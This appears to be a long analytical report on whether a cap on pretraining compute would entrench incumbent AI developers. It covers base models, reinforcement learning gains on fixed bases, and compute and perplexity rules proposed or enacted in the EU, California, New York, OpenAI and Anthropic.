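# Incumbent advantage from strong base models when only pretraining compute is capped

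## What is a base model, and what does a cap on pretraining leave free?

Companies build the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. In the first and usually largest stage, pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict text across a very large body of data. The result is a base model. Later stages train it to follow instructions, work through problems and operate software.

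Some proposals to slow AI development would limit the computation used for pretraining but leave the later stages alone (a pretraining-only cap). A company that already owned a strong base model when the cap took effect (an incumbent) could keep improving that model, while a company without one (an entrant) might have no lawful way to train one as strong. Incumbents might therefore keep pulling ahead for as long as the cap lasted, depending on what happens at each stage, what the stage costs and who can carry it out.

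### From pretraining to product

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, and some have more than a trillion. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. After trillions of these predictions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming practice, because these help predict the next token.

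Developers count the computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes of model that the non-profit Allen Institute for AI built and published in full. The larger has 32 billion weights and saw about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run, which comes to roughly 10^24 FLOP, a small amount by commercial standards. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do this work) for 90 to 100 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 newer ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch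 at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can pay.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good responses. Many developers then train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The checker may be a second model or a program that runs code the model wrote.

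RL needs problems and checkers as well as compute, and most of the compute goes into producing attempts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3. The average attempt was over 10,000 tokens long.

Far more people can do post-training than pretraining, at least at small scale. *WildTrace* (2026) put the published 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model through the same kinds of post-training, and ran the stage with paired answers on eight GPUs. At the large end, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which sells programming tools, built its own coding model without pretraining a base. The company took Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trained it further on code,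 and then ran RL at large scale.

The next step, scaffolding, needs no training. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can, for example, edit a file, run the tests, read the errors and try again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the example of Claude Code, where Anthropic got a much more capable programming assistant out of its model through design and integration. Scaffolding takes engineers' time to build. Anyone with access to a model can write it, including a firm that only rents the model through an API, a connection over which programs send requests to the owner's computers.

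Once the model is trained and in use, each answer takes some compute. Inference scaling means using more compute per answer, by letting the model reason at greater length or make several attempts. Whoever runs the model can choose to do this, and each new question requires the extra compute again.

Distillation is separate from this sequence. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Owners use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models, and outsiders can use it to imitate a model without access to its weights. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, it cannot directly advance the best models, though it can help their capabilities spread faster.

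A pretraining-only cap limits only the first of these activities. This omission was minor when legislators drafted the European Union's AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Since then, developers have put growing amounts of compute into reasoning training, text that models write to train other models, and the models that score outputs during RL. Existing methods of counting compute often miss the last two.

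### Measuring the strength of a base model

The usual measure of a base model is its log-perplexity, the average error of its next-token predictions on text held back from training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, so a perfect prediction scores zero. Suppose four tokens in a row got probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The errors are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.92, and the log-perplexity is their average, about 0.80. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.2, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

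In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for this measure in a post that also proposed industry limits based partly on it. GPT-3.5 was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, was the first to produce what he calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. The change looks modest for such a difference in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

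Log-perplexity depends on the test text (OpenAI's is its internal code) and on how the software splits text into tokens, so a fair comparison between companies needs both to match, which is possible but rare. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reporting that the company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had permission to use the text and splits it into tokens the same way. A more important limitation here is that, as Pachocki concedes, step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its log-perplexity. The measure therefore captures the base-model gap, the difference between the incumbent's base model and the best one an entrant may train, but not most of what incumbents would be free to add.

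### Why the weights can be used again

A training run produces a file of weights. The owner can copy the file and train the copy as often as it likes while keeping the original. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), for example, downloaded the weights of a small Allen Institute model as they stood at the end of its main pretraining stage and trained them further. It then fine-tuned the result, trained the fine-tuned model on paired answers, and applied RL to the model from that stage. None of these steps required repeating the original pretraining.

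Ettinger and colleagues turned the Olmo 3 base into a reasoning model, an instruction-following model that answers directly, and, at the smaller size, a set of experimental models trained with RL directly from the base. After the first release, they continued their best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as version 3.1. Companies also reuse bases they did not train. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same Kimi weights again for its next product, Composer 2.5.

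Morrison and colleagues measured the compute used to train a 32-billion-weight base model and two models built from it. The base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours, including one early round of fine-tuning. Further training took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the reasoning version and about 7,000 for the instruction-following version. A developer starting from nothing therefore needs about 1.22 million GPU-hours for its first reasoning model, while one that already owns the base needs about 97,000 for another.

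These figures somewhat understate the compute used in post-training, because they cover only the final runs. Experiments, failed attempts and searches for good settings took 82% of the compute for the whole Olmo 3 project, and over 91% in every post-training stage. Including experiments, RL for both model sizes took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, more than the final run for the large base model. So post-training can still take a lot of compute once the base model exists. Its owner still needs a research budget, and an entrant that managed to obtain an equal base would need one too. The proportions at leading companies may also differ a good deal from those for Olmo 3, which cost a few million dollars.

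### The claim as four premises

The argument that a pretraining-only cap favours incumbents rests on four premises, and each of them could turn out false.

1. The cap grandfathers existing models: their owners may still use and improve them, even though they exceed what the cap now allows. A rule that barred further training of such models, or that charged the original pretraining compute to every new version, would refute this.

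2. The cap limits pretraining only. A rule that added post-training compute to the same total would refute this, and so would one that limited what the finished product can do, whatever the route to it.

3. The free stages yield large gains, and larger ones on stronger bases. The first half fails if products on a fixed base stop improving while their owners go on spending. The second half fails if someone applies one and the same recipe to bases of different strength and the weaker bases gain as much.

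4. Entrants can neither build, buy nor copy an equal base. Here a single counterexample is enough. An entrant might match the incumbent's log-perplexity within the permitted compute by using better methods. An owner might sell or publish weights as good as the incumbents' own. Or a student model might match its teacher on tasks well outside the outputs it trained on.

The second premise is less clear than it seems because developers do not agree on where pretraining stops. Cursor's further training on code used the same next-token objective as the original pretraining, and the company calls it "continued pretraining". If a regulator classed such work as post-training, an incumbent could keep pretraining its old base in stages despite the cap. If the regulator classed it as pretraining, incumbents would lose one useful tool but keep RL, inference scaling and scaffolding.

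Cursor's case is also relevant to the fourth premise, because Cursor did acquire a base. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5, and its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), describes Cursor's access as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". So companies can buy access to a base today. But nobody has yet faced this choice under a cap, when the seller would know that the buyer could not train a substitute. Kimi K2.5 may also be weaker than the bases that the leading companies keep to themselves.

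### Keeping a lead and widening it

"Incumbents would stay ahead" and "incumbents would pull further ahead" are different predictions, and people who discuss the cap often slide from one to the other. It helps to split the lead into two parts:

lead = (incumbent's base − entrant's base) + (incumbent's later gains − entrant's later gains)

Suppose the incumbent's base model scores 60 points on some scale and the entrant's scores 50, a lead of 10. If later work adds 20 points to each, the lead stays at 10. If it adds 30 to the incumbent's model and 20 to the entrant's, the lead doubles. If it adds 20 to the incumbent's and 25 to the entrant's, the lead halves.

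If the cap holds, the first bracket can't grow, because the incumbent isn't allowed to train a larger base either. It may well shrink as better methods get more out of the permitted compute. The lead can then widen only through the second bracket. Keeping a lead requires much less than widening it. Even if the free stages added nothing for anyone, the lead would stay at the base-model gap.

The stronger prediction therefore depends mostly on the second half of the third premise. Cursor's team gave three copies of a small Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, fine-tuned each one briefly and put all three through an identical RL run. The copies with lower prediction error finished with higher rewards. An RL run that added the same number of points to every copy would have produced the same ordering, so the experiment supports a lasting lead more than a growing one. It also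 covers only one small model and one subject, code.

Large gains from post-training and scaffolding, which the cap leaves free, can work against the incumbent, because a company's skill at them then matters more relative to a given gap between base models. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged its own GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, to be worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

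## Which rules and proposals limit pretraining, and do they count later training?

The European Union, California and New York each have a law that applies to AI models based partly on how much computation went into training them. A developer that crosses the threshold takes on extra duties but may keep training, so none of these laws sets a ceiling. Two announcements from November 2026 are the closest things so far to a pretraining-only cap. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on base models, and Anthropic put off the start of its next pretraining run.

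### What the existing laws count

The EU has the most detailed counting rules. Under the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" passes 10^25 FLOP. The larger Olmo 3 base model used roughly 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of that threshold.

The EU's compute threshold does not prohibit training at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model lacks the presumed capabilities. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model equal to the most advanced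 ones.

A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as "general-purpose". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that officials chose compute because it combines the number of weights and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also note that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

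The EU threshold includes later training because it counts "cumulative" compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers must count all the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (text that models write to train other models). A developer that distils a large model into a small one must also include the compute used to train the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, if the original took 10^24 FLOP and the small model only 5 × 10^22, the small model still exceeds the 10^23 threshold.

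The EU treats companies that modify someone else's model more lightly. They take on a model developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then they need only document what they changed. If a company can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the high-risk class and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

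A third of the base model's compute is a generous allowance. The final training runs that turned the Olmo 3 base into a reasoning model took about 9% as many GPU-hours as the base. If GPU-hours are a fair stand-in for FLOP, an outside company could have done that work three times and stayed within the limit. The allowance also grows with the model. On a base that took 10^26 FLOP, a company could use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP for modifications, more than three times the threshold for the high-risk class. The FAQ does not say whether several smaller modifications are counted together toward the limit.

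Developers that had a general-purpose model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but they get no permanent exemption. The argument for incumbent advantage depends on much stronger grandfathering than this.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also impose duties. According to the Indian newspaper Business Standard, they require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model, if they cost enough.

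Lawmakers have mostly avoided counting pretraining alone. If a government turned the EU's or California's threshold into a ceiling and kept the counting rules, RL and fine-tuning would count toward the same limit as pretraining. An incumbent whose base model had already reached the ceiling could not lawfully train it further. It could still use more compute per answer or build better software around the model, because neither is training.

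Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. His criticism applies to the EU's choice of measure, even though the EU now counts compute beyond pretraining.

### A common limit on prediction error

A post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which the company published on 22 November 2026, comes closer to a pretraining-only limit. Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. After reaching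 that milestone, developers could move on to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

Pachocki's limit would apply to the prediction error a model reaches in pretraining, however much compute was used. A developer that found a way to reach the same error with a tenth of the compute would gain nothing under this limit, but under a compute cap it could use the saving to build a stronger model. For this reason, Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation non-profit METR but was speaking personally, considers perplexity a better basis for a limit than compute alone. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Tenobrus attributes a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute.

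The difference could be even larger for entrants. Suppose regulators cap pretraining at 10^26 FLOP and an incumbent has already used 5 × 10^26. An entrant can then match the incumbent only by finding methods five times as efficient. Now suppose the industry instead agrees on a log-perplexity limit of 0.70, and the incumbent's best base model is at 0.76. The entrant may use as much compute as it likes to reach 0.76 and then 0.70, where the incumbent must also stop. It is limited only by money and know-how. If the limit were instead 0.80 and the incumbent could keep its 0.76 model, the entrant could never lawfully match it while the limit lasted.

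Pachocki doesn't say which of these he has in mind. He expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave neither an initial value nor a starting date. The post also leaves open what would happen to models already past a limit, who would check the figures, and what the "other measurements" would be.

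Whether the proposal is relevant here depends on that last missing detail. If the other measurements include tests of the finished product, gains from RL would count against the limit. There is some reason to expect such tests. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. According to Business Standard, they suggested using model evaluations and measures of how well people can monitor a system to decide when it needs further safeguards. Their proposal relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

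If a limit relied mainly on perplexity, incumbents would still have plenty of room to improve their models. Perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a company could hold its base model exactly at the limit and keep adding RL and longer reasoning. thezvi, who supports tracking perplexity, objects that it misses "at least half the picture".

Pachocki lists two weaknesses of perplexity besides the difficulty of comparing companies' figures. It doesn't correspond to any task that people care about for its own sake, and nobody knows the lowest possible error, since some of what people write is unpredictable even to a perfect model. As models approach that minimum, he expects smaller reductions to bring larger jumps in ability. Limits at 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 are evenly spaced, but the last step might allow far more new capability than the one before it.

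The choice of test text also gives developers a way round the limit. Pachocki warns that OpenAI's test on its internal code is not very informative about GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what the company trained them on. A developer close to a limit could exploit this weakness by leaving most code out of pretraining, passing the test with a base model that predicts code badly, and teaching the model to program afterwards.

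Microsoft has backed part of the plan. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads the company's AI work, says that Microsoft fully supports OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and will report its pretraining progress on a common test text. The statement contains no promise to stop pretraining at any particular level. Altman went further and endorsed common limits as a way to ensure "safety and control", according to The Straits Times.

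Suleyman also suggests a way to compare models that split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, and the remedy is to report bits per byte, which spreads the error over the length of the text:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.80 whose tokens average 4 bytes scores 0.80 ÷ (0.693 × 4), or about 0.29 bits per byte. A second model with a log-perplexity of 1.00 also scores about 0.29 if its tokens average 5 bytes. Converting to bits per byte would let regulators apply one limit to both models, but companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

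### Anthropic's delayed run and the waiting period

Anthropic has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a gap of at least six weeks. Its chief executive announced the delay on 30 November in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted the time mainly to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision.

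This delayed one stage of training at one company. The voluntary measures Diario TI lists do not include a halt to RL or fine-tuning on Anthropic's existing models. Research into better methods also continued, though probably with fewer people, since the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and plans to move or hire more than 100 others, including some who lead capabilities work.

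*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect of such a delay using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland suspects that the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is weak evidence about the exact number of days because it depends on a simulation of how AI research speeds itself up. It is more plausible that researchers who keep working during the delay can begin the January run with better methods than they would have had in November, and so recover some of the lost time.

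Amodei, by contrast, calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also estimates that those companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a report by the Associated Press. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is talking about a company's place in a race and Lifland about when a capability first arrives anywhere.

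The same distinction makes the episode limited evidence about a cap. When one company delays alone, its rivals keep pretraining and may overtake it. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A common cap would also hold back those rivals and every entrant.

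The essay also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants legislators to require a longer wait of every frontier company, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend it.

Lifland expects more from the waiting periods than from the delayed run:

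| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. The proposal refers to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company that improved an old base model by RL in many small steps might never produce a single model that clearly met that description.

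A waiting period restricts what a company does with a model after training it, so it does not cap pretraining. RL on an old base model could also trigger the waiting period if it made the model capable enough.

Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier as a whole takes the same approach. He would have an agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. According to Diario TI, he prefers this to caps on compute, gives no values for the thresholds, and would apply the law only to frontier companies. An incumbent could not escape a capability threshold by switching from pretraining to RL, because the agency would test the finished model. Entrants would have more freedom than incumbents until they reached the frontier. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies may use for AI research.

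### How a broader rule can shrink to a cap on pretraining

No government has explicitly proposed a cap on pretraining alone. Such a cap could still arise by accident if legislators capped all training but regulators could reliably count only the largest runs.

To cap only pretraining, a regulator would have to define where it ends. Pachocki himself writes that better algorithms can blur the distinction between training phases. Cursor's continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 could fall on either side of the line. A rule that covers "the pretraining run" gives companies a reason to end that run early and continue training under another name. A cumulative rule like the EU's avoids this problem because it counts compute regardless of stage, but regulators then have to find all of it.

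The compute used to generate synthetic data is the easiest part to miss. A model that uses all of its trillion weights for every token needs roughly two FLOP per weight to write a token, so generating a trillion tokens of training text would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 32-billion-weight model once on that text would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at six FLOP per weight per token. An inspector who looked only at the training run would see less than a tenth of the total compute. The EU's rules do count the compute used for synthetic data, but they rely on developers to estimate it, which is awkward when the same text goes into several models or comes from a system that also serves customers. Leaving this compute out would favour incumbents in particular, because they own the strongest models for writing such text.

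A rule may also not count post-training compute that is split across many small jobs. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then runs twelve RL jobs on it for subjects such as mathematics and law, each using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each job uses only 5% as much compute as the original run, but together they use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60% as much. A cumulative rule would count this total if the jobs ran one after another on the same weights. If the company trained twelve separate copies and then distilled them into one model, the regulator would need to know that all twelve had contributed.

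The largest pretraining runs are also hard to hide, because they need so many chips working together at one site. In RL, a company can spread the model's attempts over many smaller sites. This work probably looks much like answering customers' requests to an outsider who can see only that the chips are busy.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use an existing model to help train a new one, expand a small trained model into a larger one, or use more compute when the model runs. The first three require an existing model, so whoever owns the best one benefits most from them. A rule that counted a model's past compute towards the total for any model derived from it would close those three loopholes but not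 the fourth. The EU's treatment of distilled models already goes partway towards such a rule.

Carrying compute forward requires records of every training job, every batch of synthetic data and every parent model, and the developer keeps those records. Anthropic's delay shows how little outsiders can check even for a single large run. TechTrenches, which is scornful of the announcement, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It still believes Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

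## How far can reinforcement learning and fine-tuning improve a fixed base model?

A company that is no longer allowed to pretrain can still use its compute for reinforcement learning (RL) on the base model it already owns. Published experiments show that RL produces large gains on tasks that a program can check, though the gains eventually level off. After the same RL, the better-pretrained model usually finishes ahead. There is less evidence that it also improves more, which would widen an incumbent's lead, and some evidence suggests it improves less.

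### What happens in one step of RL

RL is easiest to run where a program can tell whether an answer is right, as with a maths problem that has a known result or code that has to pass tests. Most of the studies below use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or something close to it. A training step goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often 16.
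2. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software works out each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It also limits how much a single step can change these probabilities, which keeps training stable.

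The formula for step 3 divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the second is right, so the rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. If two of the four are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1, so a right answer counts for more when it is rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

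The base model matters in large part because of the case where every answer in a group is wrong. Nobody shows the model a solution during RL, so it can only build on successes it produces itself. If a base model solves a hard problem once in 10 attempts, a group of 16 answers has about an 81% chance of containing a right one. The chance falls to about 15% at one success in 100 and under 2% at one in 1,000. A developer with a weaker base can start on easier problems or sample more attempts, but both take compute.

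Long tasks make this worse. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of training in which RL gives a reward only if every decision in a sequence is right. If each decision is right with probability P, a sequence of T decisions succeeds with probability P^T. With six decisions, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts, while one that gets each right 90% of the time succeeds in 53%. The weaker model therefore spends longer on a plateau where it hardly improves.

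### How much RL adds before it levels off

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 models showed how much a developer could gain from a fairly small amount of RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, only 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. Other companies soon used much more RL. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model.

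Khatri and colleagues then spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours of their own measuring how RL gains grow with compute. They found that the pass rate on maths problems held back from training follows an S-curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then flattens:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. On a model with 8 billion weights, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results were close to the prediction, which is good evidence that RL has a ceiling for a given model, set of problems and training method.

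The ceiling can move while the base model stays the same, though. In one early comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs varied by only about 0.02. Once the team had combined this change with its other improvements, it made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model. Larger batches of problems also raised the ceiling, as did letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. An incumbent whose model has levelled off with one method could therefore start improving it again with a better one, and can always add new problems. An entrant could use the better method too if somebody publishes it, as Khatri and colleagues did with theirs.

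Philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the best-known argument that gains from RL will run out. It compares how much information pretraining and RL provide. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits to learn from, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before a checker marks the answer right or wrong, which provides at most one bit. That is about 30,000 times less information per token, and on long software tasks the ratio may exceed a million.

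Ord also estimates, from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, that raising a score on a hard maths test from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. He estimates that a gain on the scale of GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much. At that rate, RL was an efficient use of compute only while companies were doing very little of it.

The information argument doesn't establish such a shallow slope by itself. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic scale would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. For the slope to be shallower, RL would have to become less efficient as training went on. That may be happening, because answers tend to grow longer. By Ord's figures, DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition maths test at release and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025.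 But developers can work on limiting that growth. The millionfold figure is even less certain, since it combines the slope with a rough conversion between training compute and compute per answer. Ord also acknowledges that a bit of information about whether a task succeeded may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of an internet comment.

If Ord is roughly right, incumbents would keep a lead under a cap but would have trouble widening it, because later gains would be small for everyone. He also suspects that RL gains are mostly limited to the subjects a company trains on. Some experiments support this. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on maths problems and saw steady improvement on other maths tests, but very little on code and science questions. On logic puzzles, the larger models got worse. A company that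 wants broad improvement from a fixed base may have to pay for training in each subject separately, while an entrant that needs only one subject can spend all its money on that one.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything its base could not already do. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. It then has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 40%, the improvement looks like a new ability when each model gets only one attempt.

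*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, is the main source for the sceptical view. In one of their RL runs, the model's single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while its score with 256 attempts fell. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, and it stopped solving a few that the base model had rarely solved. If that were all RL did, the base model would set a hard limit on what its owner could achieve during a cap.

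Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a project that used RL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, with several measures to keep training stable. Its developers reported solution strategies beyond what the base model could do.

More recent work mostly finds both effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 maths problems, then tested them with up to 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in maths, matched Yue's, with a better score for one attempt and a worse one for 1,024. On BoxNet, a task where the base model rarely succeeded, RL raised the Qwen model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

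Even that gain might not come from new approaches. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise the score at 1,024 attempts just by making a rare but valid approach more common. They also found that 12.7% of the Qwen model's answers after RL used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds, since an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

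The effects of RL can be observed more directly in chess, because there are few legal moves and researchers can read the probability a model gives to each. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on human games and then ran RL on chess puzzles. RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles, but on hard ones it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why RL improved scores with one attempt much more than scores with 16.

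The effect of RL also depends on whether supervised fine-tuning comes first. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found that RL after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the score with one attempt but lowered it with 32, as the sceptics would expect. When they applied RL directly to the base model, both scores rose. They suspect that the fine-tuning, not RL, narrows the range of answers the model will try.

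*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers a little evidence that model size affects how far RL can improve a base model. As the number of attempts rose to 16, RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed well ahead of their bases, while the advantage of a 1.5-billion-weight model shrank. Sixteen attempts is too few to say much about what the bases could not do at all.

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) sensibly argues that a claim that RL expands abilities must specify what else changed. Experiments that report new abilities differ in whether they trained for longer, added solutions from outside the model, counted success differently or let the model interact with its environment for more steps.

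I think this dispute matters less for a cap on pretraining than its prominence suggests. Hardly any customers sample 1,024 answers from a model, and for most work nobody has a checker that could pick out the right one. Raising a success rate from 1% to 40% is worth a lot to a customer whether or not the model already had the ability. The dispute matters more for how long an incumbent could keep improving, because the gains from making existing abilities reliable must eventually run out.

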